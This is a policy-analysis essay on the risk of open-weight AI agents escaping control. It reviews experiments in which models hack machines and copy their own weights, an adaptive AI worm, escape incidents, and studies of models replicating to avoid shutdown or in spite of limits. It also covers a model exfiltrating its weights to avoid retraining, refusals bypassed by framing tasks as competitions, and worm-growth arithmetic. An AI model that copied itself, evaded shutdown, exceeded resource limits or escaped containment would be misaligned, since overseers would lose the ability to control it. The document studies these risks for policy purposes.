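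Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best two, built on Mistral Large and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, succeeded seven times. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded three times. More capable models generally did better. The agents had to work out the procedure themselves, including which software the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements.

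OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their own models in 2024 and early 2025 and found that the models could complete only a few of the key steps. Pan and colleagues think those tests didn't bring out the models' full ability, and complain that neither company described its harness well enough for others to repeat the tests.

But the researchers gave the agents in Pan's experiment credentials for the target, a separate compartment on the same physical server, so the agents didn't have to break in. The experiment mostly measured whether a model could do a system administrator's job. An agent copying itself to a machine without authorization would also need that skill, but only after it had gained access.

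### Breaking in and then copying

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published the experiment by Air and colleagues, which tested whether an agent could break into a machine and copy a model onto it. The agent started on one machine and received the address of another, which ran a web application with a single planted flaw. It had to find the flaw, use it to take control of the second machine, and install a model there that responded to requests. The open models installed their own weights. The closed models have no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B.

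| Model | Weights installed | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (open) | Its own | 25 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | Its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | Its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | Its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
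| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task, and some models refused often. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs. Excluding refusals makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could do, since an attacker can reword the request or train the refusals away. Someone who simply downloaded the model and asked would succeed less often.

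Air and colleagues point out that the small Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, at 33% each. The comparison somewhat favors the open model, because GPT-5.4 had to move and start a much larger set of weights. The samples are also small. With 48 runs, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3.6-27B's result is about 22% to 47%.

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, entirely because the newer model was better at moving the weights and getting them working after it took control of the target. Opus 4 took control in all 36 of its runs but usually failed at these later steps, while Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and usually completed them. The planted flaws were too easy to show whether Opus 4.6 was also better at hacking.

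The open models also failed in many runs after breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 of its 47 runs but produced only nine working copies. Once copying began, runs typically failed because the agent ran out of room in its working memory or a transfer took too long. A better harness might fix both problems without changing the model.

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and used them as starting points for attacks on new targets with different flaws. The success rate was 19% for the first hop, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

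The researchers also ran one continuous chain of copies with Qwen3.6-27B, using four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. A person started the first agent with a single prompt. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy, which did the same to the third, and so on to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. This shows that a chain of copies is possible outside a single laboratory server, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often such a chain would work.

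### When copying turns into growth

The calculations here are arithmetic based on Palisade's figures, not results that Palisade reported.

Suppose Qwen3.5-122B gets a single try at each of the three hops. The chance that all three succeed is

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. Multiplying the rates is reasonable because each later hop began from a copy that already worked. Counting the refusals as failures would lower the chance to about one in 11,000. If Qwen3.6-27B kept its 33% rate at every hop, which nobody has measured, it would complete the chain about once in 27 tries.

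A worm (a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine) can keep spreading even if some attempts fail, because each copy can attack several machines. If a copy makes *n* attempts before somebody removes it, and each works with probability *p*, it produces *n* × *p* new copies on average. The number of copies tends to grow if this average is above one, and the worm tends to die out if it is below one. Epidemiologists use the same rule for infections.

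| Chance that an attempt works | Attempts each copy needs for growth | New copies per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B, third hop) | 17 | 1.02 |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B, first hop) | 6 | 1.14 |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 4 | 1.32 |
| 81% (Claude Opus 4.6, installing Qwen) | 2 | 1.62 |

One more attempt per copy can turn decline into growth. If a worm starts with 100 copies, each copy makes three attempts to replicate, and 33% of attempts succeed, the tenth generation will have about 90 copies. With four attempts per copy, it will have about 1,600. Luck also matters when there are few copies. Even with four attempts per copy, a worm that started as a single copy would die out about 45% of the time.

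A low success rate offers little protection if targets are plentiful and nobody removes the copies. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the Qwen agent took about 50 minutes per successful hop. At that pace it could make four attempts in three to four hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, though an agent that moves huge files may be much easier to notice than a typical intruder.

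Palisade's public simulator runs this kind of calculation with Opus's results and arrives at 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the experiment. Palisade calls the figure an upper limit, and it has little value as a forecast.

### A worm in a simulated company

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a team based mainly at the University of Toronto (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with many targets to choose from. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model, published in 2025, that fits on one data-centre GPU, the kind of chip that runs large models. It started on a single machine with no map of the network or list of flaws.

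The team ran 15 seven-day trials without human help. On average, the worm correctly identified flaws on 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and put a running copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

Only 44% of the model's attempts to take over a machine worked, and most failures came from mistakes in its attack code. But when one copy failed against a machine, another could try later with a different approach. Conditions favoured the worm under the growth rule, because nobody was removing copies and each could keep trying for days.

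Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks need. The Toronto worm chose its attack after examining each machine. Guan and colleagues also gave it three targets with flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given published information about those flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one flaw would therefore not have stopped the worm, although each patch would have left it fewer ways in.

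The headline number mostly counts copies of the harness, not copies of the model. The team had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several trials at once, so all the agents relied on a shared pool of GPUs to run the model. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm installed and started its own model in 69% of 32 attempts.

Most copies would not need their own model. Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs, and a copy on any other machine sends its queries to one that does. This lets the worm spread to a cheap camera that could never run a large model. Defenders could stop copies on ordinary machines from planning new attacks by taking the GPU machines offline, but they would have to find every one the copies rely on, because the worm switches to another when one goes down.

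The researchers also did much of the work that made the worm reliable. The model often made errors when installing itself, so they built tools to handle the routine steps. With those tools, 88% of successful takeovers led to a running copy. The researchers have withheld their code, whereas Palisade published its own. Anyone building a similar worm would need considerable skill, or a model that has it.

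Some open models can already write a simple version of the necessary software. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could write a program that copies itself, and counted a success only if a copy of the copy also worked. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, succeeded. Eighteen other models, all small or compressed enough for the researchers to run on their own hardware, failed. Such a minimal program is presumably much simpler than the Toronto harness, so the result doesn't mean that these models could have built the worm.

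### Spreading to cheap devices

The Palisade and Toronto agents both depended on data-centre GPUs. A worm that could run its model on ordinary consumer devices would have far more potential hosts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes experiments on this possibility that Anthropic published in October 2026.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, set up a running model on eight of nine kinds of hardware, from hobbyist boards to large servers. In another, Anthropic divided a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model among 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes generated 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, roughly 18 words a minute. At that speed, an agent that had to produce 100,000 tokens to take over its next target would need about three days.

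In the third experiment, GLM-5.2 directed an agent that spread through eight simulated Android devices, which Anthropic had deliberately left open. The agent reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller Llama model on each one. No other open model that Anthropic tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

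So no model that fits on a cheap device can manage the spread yet. Tom's Hardware concludes that the threat is impractical for now. Anthropic expects this to change, and warned that such worms could become feasible by the end of 2026, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*. Palisade's results give some support to this expectation, since Qwen3.6-27B did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. But Qwen3.6-27B still ran on a data-centre GPU in that experiment, and a television box has far less computing power.

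### What the experiments left out

| Requirement | Pan and colleagues | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Researchers supplied it | Researchers supplied it | Agent searched a closed network |
| Getting in | Researchers supplied the login | Agent used a planted flaw | Agent used planted flaws |
| Installing its own model | Yes | Yes, for open models | Yes, in a separate test |
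| Repeating the process | Not tested | Three hops | Up to seven generations |
| Earning money | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Surviving removal by defenders | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

In their main experiments, all three teams told the agents to copy themselves, so the success rates measure ability and not whether an agent would copy itself unprompted. Pan and colleagues also ran a scenario without that instruction and reported that some agents copied themselves anyway.

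To spread on the open internet, an agent would have to find machines it can reach, with a flaw it can exploit and enough computing power to run its model. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. Few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. The Toronto worm searched for its own targets, but every machine on its network had at least one flaw. If only one machine in a hundred had been vulnerable, the worm would have spent most of its time on attacks that could not work.

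This could greatly change the growth calculation. Suppose Qwen3.6-27B picked machines at random and one in fifty was suitable. Its success rate per machine would fall from 33% to about 0.7%, and each copy would have to try more than 150 machines before it was removed. It could rule out many of them quickly, so the effort required would depend on how well it could search, which nobody has measured.

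*Defences.* Neither network had the security software that companies normally use to spot and block intruders. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks to The Guardian, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thinks even a medium level of monitoring would make the outcome much less frightening, because sending 100 gigabytes across a company network after every break-in would attract attention. Guan and colleagues say they tested their worm on a worst-case network, in which every machine could reach every other, and that even basic divisions between parts of the network would have limited the worm substantially.

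O'Reilly's point about file sizes is strongest for an ordinary office network. Machines that can run a large model often belong to organisations that routinely move large models, so the transfer may look normal there. Smaller models also have smaller files. But the Toronto worm did not try to hide, and a worm that did would probably have to spread more slowly. TechRadar reports that Anthropic sees this trade-off as an advantage for defenders.

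Other outside experts accept the results but question what they mean. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, calls Palisade's agent "a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in the same article, says a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself now because it needs too much computing power. The smaller open models that Palisade used need far less hardware. Watkins is more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack. That is a good reason to prioritize ordinary cybercrime today, but a criminal could also release a worm and lose control of it.

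*Money.* None of these agents had to pay for anything. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 a month. An agent would have to earn twice that to rent a machine for itself and another for one copy. Anthropic suggests a hypothetical scenario in which a worm sells its services on a freelancing site. An agent that steals all its computing power doesn't need an income, but it can replace lost machines only by breaking into more.

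Pan and colleagues told some of their agents to avoid being shut down, and some of those agents succeeded. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a somewhat harder test, in which an automatic process frees resources by repeatedly shutting down services the agent has set up. Both tests are much easier than evading a security team that knows it has an intruder and is looking for every copy.

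Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade told The Guardian that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. His colleagues' chain through four countries suggests one difficulty, since defenders would need cooperation from hosting companies and police in several places. But no defenders tried to stop the agent in that experiment. The Toronto team says its worm could retake machines that defenders had cleaned and would survive the loss of any particular group of machines, but nobody tried to clean or disconnect any machines in its trials.

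How soon defenders notice the worm may matter more than its design. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its small network, which is slow for a worm but faster than the ten days a typical company takes to notice an intruder. If defenders noticed on the second day, most copies would have had time for only a few attempts. Researchers could measure this without risk to the public by letting a security team hunt the worm on an isolated network and counting the copies still running a month later. Millidge's condition is about agents that survive, so this experiment would be more informative than another demonstration of copying.

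## What openness adds to the risk of escaped agents

If an escaped agent relies on a closed model, the developer can stop it by cutting off its access. Nobody could have done that to the Qwen agent that Palisade sent through four countries, because every copy had its own model. But to be dangerous, an agent also has to get into machines and set up working copies, and a closed model was the best at this in Palisade's tests. The question is how much open release adds to a danger that capable models would pose anyway.

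### What an agent gains from public weights

If the agent in that experiment had relied on a closed model, the developer could have noticed that one account was being used to break into machines in several countries and shut it down. The copies might have stolen other customers' logins, but the developer could have shut down those accounts too. As Guan and colleagues point out, a provider's refusals and usage limits have no effect on a worm that doesn't use a provider.

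An agent that spreads an open model can sometimes download the weights rather than carry them with it. Most of Palisade's successful agents copied the files from the machine they started on, but some downloaded them from Hugging Face, which Air and colleagues had not suggested. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. A closed model that escaped would have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself, and might then need specialised machines to run on. Spreading a published model would be much easier, though the copies would be only as capable as that model. Open weights could help an escaped agent that runs on a closed model as well as one that runs on an open model.

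Refusals are a weak barrier in open models. Palisade didn't need to train them away, because the Qwen models refused inconsistently and often complied when the prompt presented the task as a hacking competition or a safety test. But closed models were not reliably stricter. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 runs and Opus 4 in none of 36. The AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a general way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can still intervene after refusals fail.

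Anyone with a suitable computer can also deliberately start an agent on an open model. Air and colleagues think criminals and groups linked to governments would have reasons to, such as spying, evading sanctions or keeping access to systems they have already broken into. The software that ran Palisade's open models is public too, so nobody would need a company's permission for any part of the attempt.

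These advantages depend heavily on a model's size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, so very few machines could hold a copy. Qwen3.6-27B is about a hundred times smaller and runs on one GPU. An agent that spreads by copying itself may gain more from a small, fairly capable model than from the strongest open model. Someone who watches only the most capable open models could therefore miss the releases that matter most for escape.

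### Closed agents escape too

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release amplifies, because they have found no substantial evidence that it belongs there. The omission is reasonable, but the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because the developer might never find out if someone's modified copy of a model began to act on its own.

Their framework also includes the risk that changes made by many users can produce behaviour nobody expected. Such changes could lead to an agent that ignores its instructions and keeps running.

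The incidents of summer 2026 provide the better argument against blaming openness. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had reached real organisations' systems during tests, according to a Chinese news report by 衡宇 (2026), *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*. In August, the security company Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had got onto the internet during a test (Moon, 2026, *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*).

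The open model did the least harm of the three, since it looked up answers and attacked nobody. The test used software from the AI Security Institute, which disagrees with Frontier Security about who was responsible for the gap the model used.

Millidge expected that by the time open-source agents could escape, the laboratories would have more capable ones that "might be much more robustly controlled". The summer's incidents weaken the prediction about control, because two of the best-funded laboratories in the world failed to keep their agents inside tests meant to contain them.

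The incidents don't refute it, partly because the closed models were not running as customers would use them. Business Standard reports that they were either unreleased or had their safeguards deliberately lowered for testing, while Kimi K3 was already public. Control also includes being able to respond after an escape. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs for problems, and a laboratory that finds one can stop running the model. Moonshot can't review or stop runs of the Kimi K3 copies that other people have downloaded. These reports also describe models reaching outside systems, but not setting up lasting copies of themselves there.

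Incident counts can't settle whether open or closed agents are more likely to escape, because nobody has records for open models comparable to those for closed ones. Closed models are also generally more capable, and their developers put them through very demanding tests and can review what happened. The summer's incidents show that an agent can escape even when its model's weights aren't public. Open release mainly adds to the danger by letting more people start such an agent and by leaving nobody able to withdraw the model it runs on.

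### Whether agents try to copy themselves

An agent that can replicate may have no tendency to do so. The AI Security Institute reports that success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it found no evidence that models were attempting to replicate spontaneously. This finding comes only from tests of 2025 models. The institute notes that models can sometimes tell a test from real use, so they may behave differently outside tests.

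Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 21 models and found that more than half had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Each model acted as an online service in a cluster, a group of machines that can run many copies of the same program. The models had tools for starting more copies but were never instructed to do so.

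In one scenario, a service received more requests than it could handle, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Zhang and colleagues ran each scenario ten times per model and counted how often the agent started more copies than the task required. The table gives results for nine of the models.

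| Model | Too many copies when overloaded | Too many copies when facing shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B (open) | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning (open) | 80% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3 (open) | 10% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 10% | 60% |
| o4-mini (closed) | 60% | 30% |

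Open models look more reckless under overload, and closed models under threat of shutdown. The paper's main results cover thirteen set-ups, with some models tested both with and without a reasoning step. Across these set-ups, open models average 64% and closed ones 14% under overload, compared with 24% and 60% under threat of shutdown. The open models' lower average under threat of shutdown may partly reflect a lack of skill, since most of them never managed to move their service out of the group that was being shut down. These results don't suggest that open models are consistently more inclined to copy themselves.

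The experiment may also be weak evidence about escape. Starting more copies is the normal way to handle a busy service, and the agents did it on machines where they were already running. The closed models ran on their developers' servers, so their extra copies contained the agent's software but no weights. In the shutdown scenario, the agent's stated mission was to keep the service available, and Zhang and colleagues counted setting up a separate copy as completing the task. An agent that starts five copies when three would do is wasteful and could cause trouble in a data centre, but it isn't necessarily trying to escape.

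A variation of the first scenario is closer to the worrying case because the instructions forbade the agent to use the cluster's resources. Copying fell from nine runs in ten to two for o4-mini, and from ten to none for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Qwen3-32B without reasoning still copied itself in nine runs. The paper says the Claude models complied perfectly, but its table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 started copies in all ten runs, though never too many. When the researchers added that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three runs instead of two. One extra run in ten could easily be chance, but the researchers call it a concerning tendency to ignore limits under threat.

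The same laboratory used a similar test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, so the two reports are not fully independent. Both reports are compatible with the AI Security Institute's finding, because models may start copies of themselves when this helps with an assigned task but show no sign of doing so for its own sake.

Training can give a model an inclination to survive. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. In a controlled test, the model copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Air and colleagues also expect this inclination to become more likely as laboratories train models to pursue long-term goals, because an agent that keeps running gets more done. This applies to both open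 and closed models.

Anyone can further train an open model. If one in 10,000 of the roughly 170,000 models built on Qwen had acquired a tendency to keep itself running (an invented figure), there would be 17 such models, and nobody is checking for them. Someone who wants a self-copying agent also doesn't have to wait for that behavior to arise on its own. They can train it in or write it in the prompt, as Palisade did. Evidence that models don't replicate spontaneously is therefore much more reassuring about accidents than about deliberate release.

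### Which code would count

Millidge's condition is about open-source developers "releasing code to produce capable agents", and doesn't mention weights. A harness that works only with a closed model could fit that wording, but he also requires the agents to survive independently, and an agent isn't independent if a company can switch off its model. In practice, the code would have to work with weights that the agent can keep, which today usually means published ones.

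The dangerous code is harder to identify. Palisade ran its open models in Codex CLI and Qwen Code CLI, ordinary programming tools that it did not adapt to the task. If tools like these are enough, the dangerous code is already public and has many legitimate uses, and the only difference between a programming assistant and a self-copying agent is the prompt.

The Toronto experiment suggests that specialised code matters much more. Guan and colleagues think that models that fit on one GPU, which earlier researchers had dismissed as too weak for this kind of attack, mostly lack information rather than the ability to make decisions. For example, a small model might work out that a website's database is open to attack but not know exactly what to type. The Toronto harness supplies that missing detail, keeps a record of what the agent has found, and splits each decision among several specialised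 prompts.

The two results are consistent if the harness matters more for harder tasks. Palisade's agent had one simple target, while the Toronto worm had to find its way through a whole network. Withholding specialised code is therefore useful for now. It will probably become less useful as small models learn more and make fewer mistakes, because a general-purpose harness could then be enough for harder targets.

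The danger might also build up gradually. In *Agentic Mess*, a fictional scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, open-source developers keep improving shared agent templates to compete with the big laboratories' models. Small groups test new versions privately before publishing them, and one group releases an agent that can improve itself. The story illustrates a problem with Millidge's wording, though it isn't evidence that this will happen. If hundreds of people each publish a modest improvement, there may be no single release that obviously meets the condition.

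### Publishing or withholding an agent

Palisade published its prompts, setup scripts, test machine configuration and records of its runs. Air and colleagues report this but don't explain why. Palisade probably did it partly so that other researchers could repeat the work. It may also have seen little need to withhold the material, because the models and harnesses were already public and the targets were easy exercises.

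The release still gives a would-be attacker a working starting point. It includes prompts from an experiment with 22 variations, some of which avoided refusals better than others. Anyone can now try to raise the success rate by improving the software around the model.

Guan and colleagues withheld their worm's code and left parts of its design out of the paper. They wanted to publish enough for other scientists to judge the threat without giving much help to people who would build such a worm. They consulted their university and informed several Canadian government bodies before publication. They also didn't add features that would help the worm hide, because they could demonstrate the threat without them.

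The researchers are withholding the code, but they plan to publish the test network and their methods for containing the worm so that others can develop defences safely. The university is setting up a process through which other researchers, once vetted, could request the code. Until that process works, outsiders have to take much of the result on trust. The paper outlines the harness, so a skilled team could probably build something similar without the original code. Withholding the code delays such a team, but nobody knows by how much.

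The two groups made different decisions partly because they had built different things. The Toronto worm could choose its own targets, so publishing it would have come much closer to meeting Millidge's condition, and Guan and colleagues had good reason to be more careful. Palisade's release doesn't meet the condition, because nothing in it has been shown to find targets on the open internet or survive attempts to remove it.

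### Agents that are supposed to pay their own way

Other developers have published code that they advertise as a way for agents to survive. Sigil's *Automaton*, a project from early 2026 by a pseudonymous developer, is advertised as the first AI that can earn its own existence and replicate without a human. Its open-source licence lets anyone use and change the code.

According to the project's description, a new agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet and starts work on a prompt from the person who launched it. It pays for its own computing. When its balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can start another by renting a virtual machine, putting money in the new agent's wallet and writing its prompt. An agent can also change its own code, except for some protected files. These include rules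 that it must never harm people and must accept being shut down rather than harm anyone.

These are the project's own claims. The code and licence are public, but there seems to be no independent evidence that any of these agents has earned enough to cover its costs, let alone pay for a second agent. The protected rules are also weaker than they sound, since anyone who downloads the code can delete them before starting an agent.

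As published, Automaton doesn't meet Millidge's condition, even if it works. The agents run on one company's service, Conway Cloud, which could shut them down. Its description names four models, of which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 are closed and only Kimi K2.5 is open. A new agent is a copy of the software with its own wallet, not a copy of a model's weights. The person who launched it keeps the right to inspect everything it does.

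Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objected to the project on 19 February 2026. ForkLog reports that he thought increasing the distance between AI systems and human feedback was bad for the world. He wrote that it mostly produces worthless content for now, but he feared an irreversible outcome once AI becomes powerful enough to be truly dangerous. He objected more to the project's aim than to what its agents can do today.

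*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper from the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, treats agents like these as a likely direction of development. It notes that people have already tried using agents to trade and freelance for profit, but that technical barriers remain.

Open weights would remove one of those barriers. Someone could change Automaton to use a small open model on machines rented from several ordinary hosting companies, and no single provider could then stop all the copies. Each copy would still have to earn enough every month to pay the rent on its machine.

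## Release rules developers could tie to the two conditions

To apply Millidge's conditions, a developer must first turn them into rules that specify a test to run before release and a decision that follows from the result. Moonshot has come closest to stating such a rule for the frontier condition. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

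This applies Millidge's frontier condition to hacking alone. The limit is weak because the absolute frontier includes closed models that few people can use. Anthropic offers its strongest hacking models only to selected organisations, so most criminals can't get them. Moonshot could keep its promise and still publish the best hacking model that most attackers have ever had. A stricter rule would compare the new model with the best one that unvetted customers can already use, with that model's safeguards switched on.

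### Scrutiny that rises with the frontier

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November uses three levels of scrutiny. For a model well below the best closed ones, Tse and colleagues recommend a simplified evaluation and leave the rest to self-governance by the industry and the open-model community. A model that matches the best closed ones should go through standardised tests, and its developer should follow shared safety guidance. A model that beats them needs the most intensive testing before release, an external audit and continuous monitoring afterwards.

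The framework doesn't specify how many points or months separate the levels, and GLM-5.3 could fit any of them. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology report from IT之家, cites Z.AI figures that put the model level with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in general ability. Z.AI's own model page, *GLM-5.3*, shows it leading Claude Fable 5 in finding known flaws by about 11 tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, which could easily be luck. It solved 130 of 869 ExploitGym tasks, which involve turning flaws into attacks, in six hours, while the best closed model in the comparison solved 293.

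A developer that wanted light scrutiny could choose the last of these results, so it would be safer to test a model at the highest level it reaches in any dangerous field. GLM-5.3 would then need at least the standardised tests, and an outside audit if a repeat of the flaw-finding test confirmed the lead.

The highest level also requires monitoring that an open developer can't fully provide, because nobody can monitor a model running on someone else's computer. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs of misuse, such as abuse of similar closed models, altered copies on public sites, and warnings from other developers. They cite Meta, which acknowledges in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework that methods for monitoring open models are still immature.

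The scale determines how carefully to check a model, but a model that outperformed every closed one could still pass the checks. Millidge would treat the lead itself as a reason not to release it.

### Green, yellow and red

Tse and colleagues base the release decision on three risk zones. A model is in the *green zone* if the remaining risk is acceptable even after someone retrains it to cause harm. Its developer can then publish the weights, with ordinary safety documentation and a way for users to report problems.

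In the *yellow zone*, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host the model take extra precautions. The developer can offer the model through an API while it decides whether to release the weights, give access to vetted researchers, or approve downloads user by user. A model enters the *red zone* when it crosses a limit set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. The developer then suspends the release until it reassesses the model.

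The yellow zone is hard to apply to open models because most of its precautions end when the weights go public. A few weeks of restricted access may show that a model is green, but they don't make a yellow model safer. A yellow model's weights should stay private unless the developer has safeguards that still work after release or society develops better defences, which affect where the framework sets its four-factor threshold.

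A published model can also turn red later, if people bring out abilities that its developer missed. GLM-5.2 shows how this might happen. Z.AI published it in June 2026 without a safety framework, and the safety non-profit SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Two months later, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Z.AI says that the two models share a base model, so the whole gain came from later training, and that hacking ability grew faster than it expected.

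Another well-funded team could presumably have trained the published GLM-5.2 further in a similar way. Even if Z.AI had judged GLM-5.3 to be red and kept it private, much of what went into it would already have been public. A developer therefore needs to estimate what further training could add to a model, and the history of its own models is probably its best guide.

Tse and colleagues say that once a published model is rated red, the response has to come from everyone else who handles it. Hosting sites can check who downloads it and watch for altered versions. Cloud companies that run it for customers can vet those customers or stop offering it.

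These measures would work best against very large models. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, so many people who wanted to misuse it would have to rent machines. A cloud company can't do much about a small model that runs on a single chip at home. The measures would also need to take effect quickly, since Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

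### What Chinese developers did in 2026

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, as Axios reported, held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners access. It published the weights on 28 August.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes these as temporary guardrails and contrasts them with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. One restriction in GLM-5.3's licence outlasted the two weeks. According to IT之家, organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion must go through a safety review before offering the model as a service. This covers the largest cloud companies, which could expose the model to millions of users, but it doesn't prevent criminals from misusing private copies.

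Z.AI also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights, according to the journalists Ding and Anderson, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Two weeks is still very little time for defenders. If they took five months on average to get protection working, as Commey assumes for selected defenders, only about 9% would have had it when the weights came out.

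Tencent and Moonshot changed the models themselves. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent limited the hacking-related training of its Hy4 model to defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November and published the weights on 20 November, with a report on its safety tests. Two of its own security laboratories found no obvious offensive risk, according to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*.

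Defence and attack are hard to separate here. IT之家 reports that Tencent's defensive data included proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw is real by triggering it. ExploitBench counts triggering a flaw as the first step of an attack. Tencent's own staff did the audit, so an outside test of the published weights would be more convincing.

Moonshot removed hacking-related data and practice environments from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills. Ding and Anderson link the changes at these companies to a government proposal to ban exports of offensive AI tools, so the developers may have been responding to expected regulation as much as to their own tests.

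Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, and said that smaller versions would follow soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Ding and Anderson present this as part of the same move towards caution, but Alibaba had started earlier. Jordamøn (2026) writes in *The open-source runway* that Alibaba first withheld the weights of a major model in September 2025, with Qwen3-Max, and attributes the change to its targets for cloud revenue. Qwen4-Max is therefore poor evidence that Alibaba follows a safety rule. Withholding the weights still keeps a strong model out of circulation, but a company that does so to make money could publish weights again if that became more profitable.

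### Which safeguards survive publication

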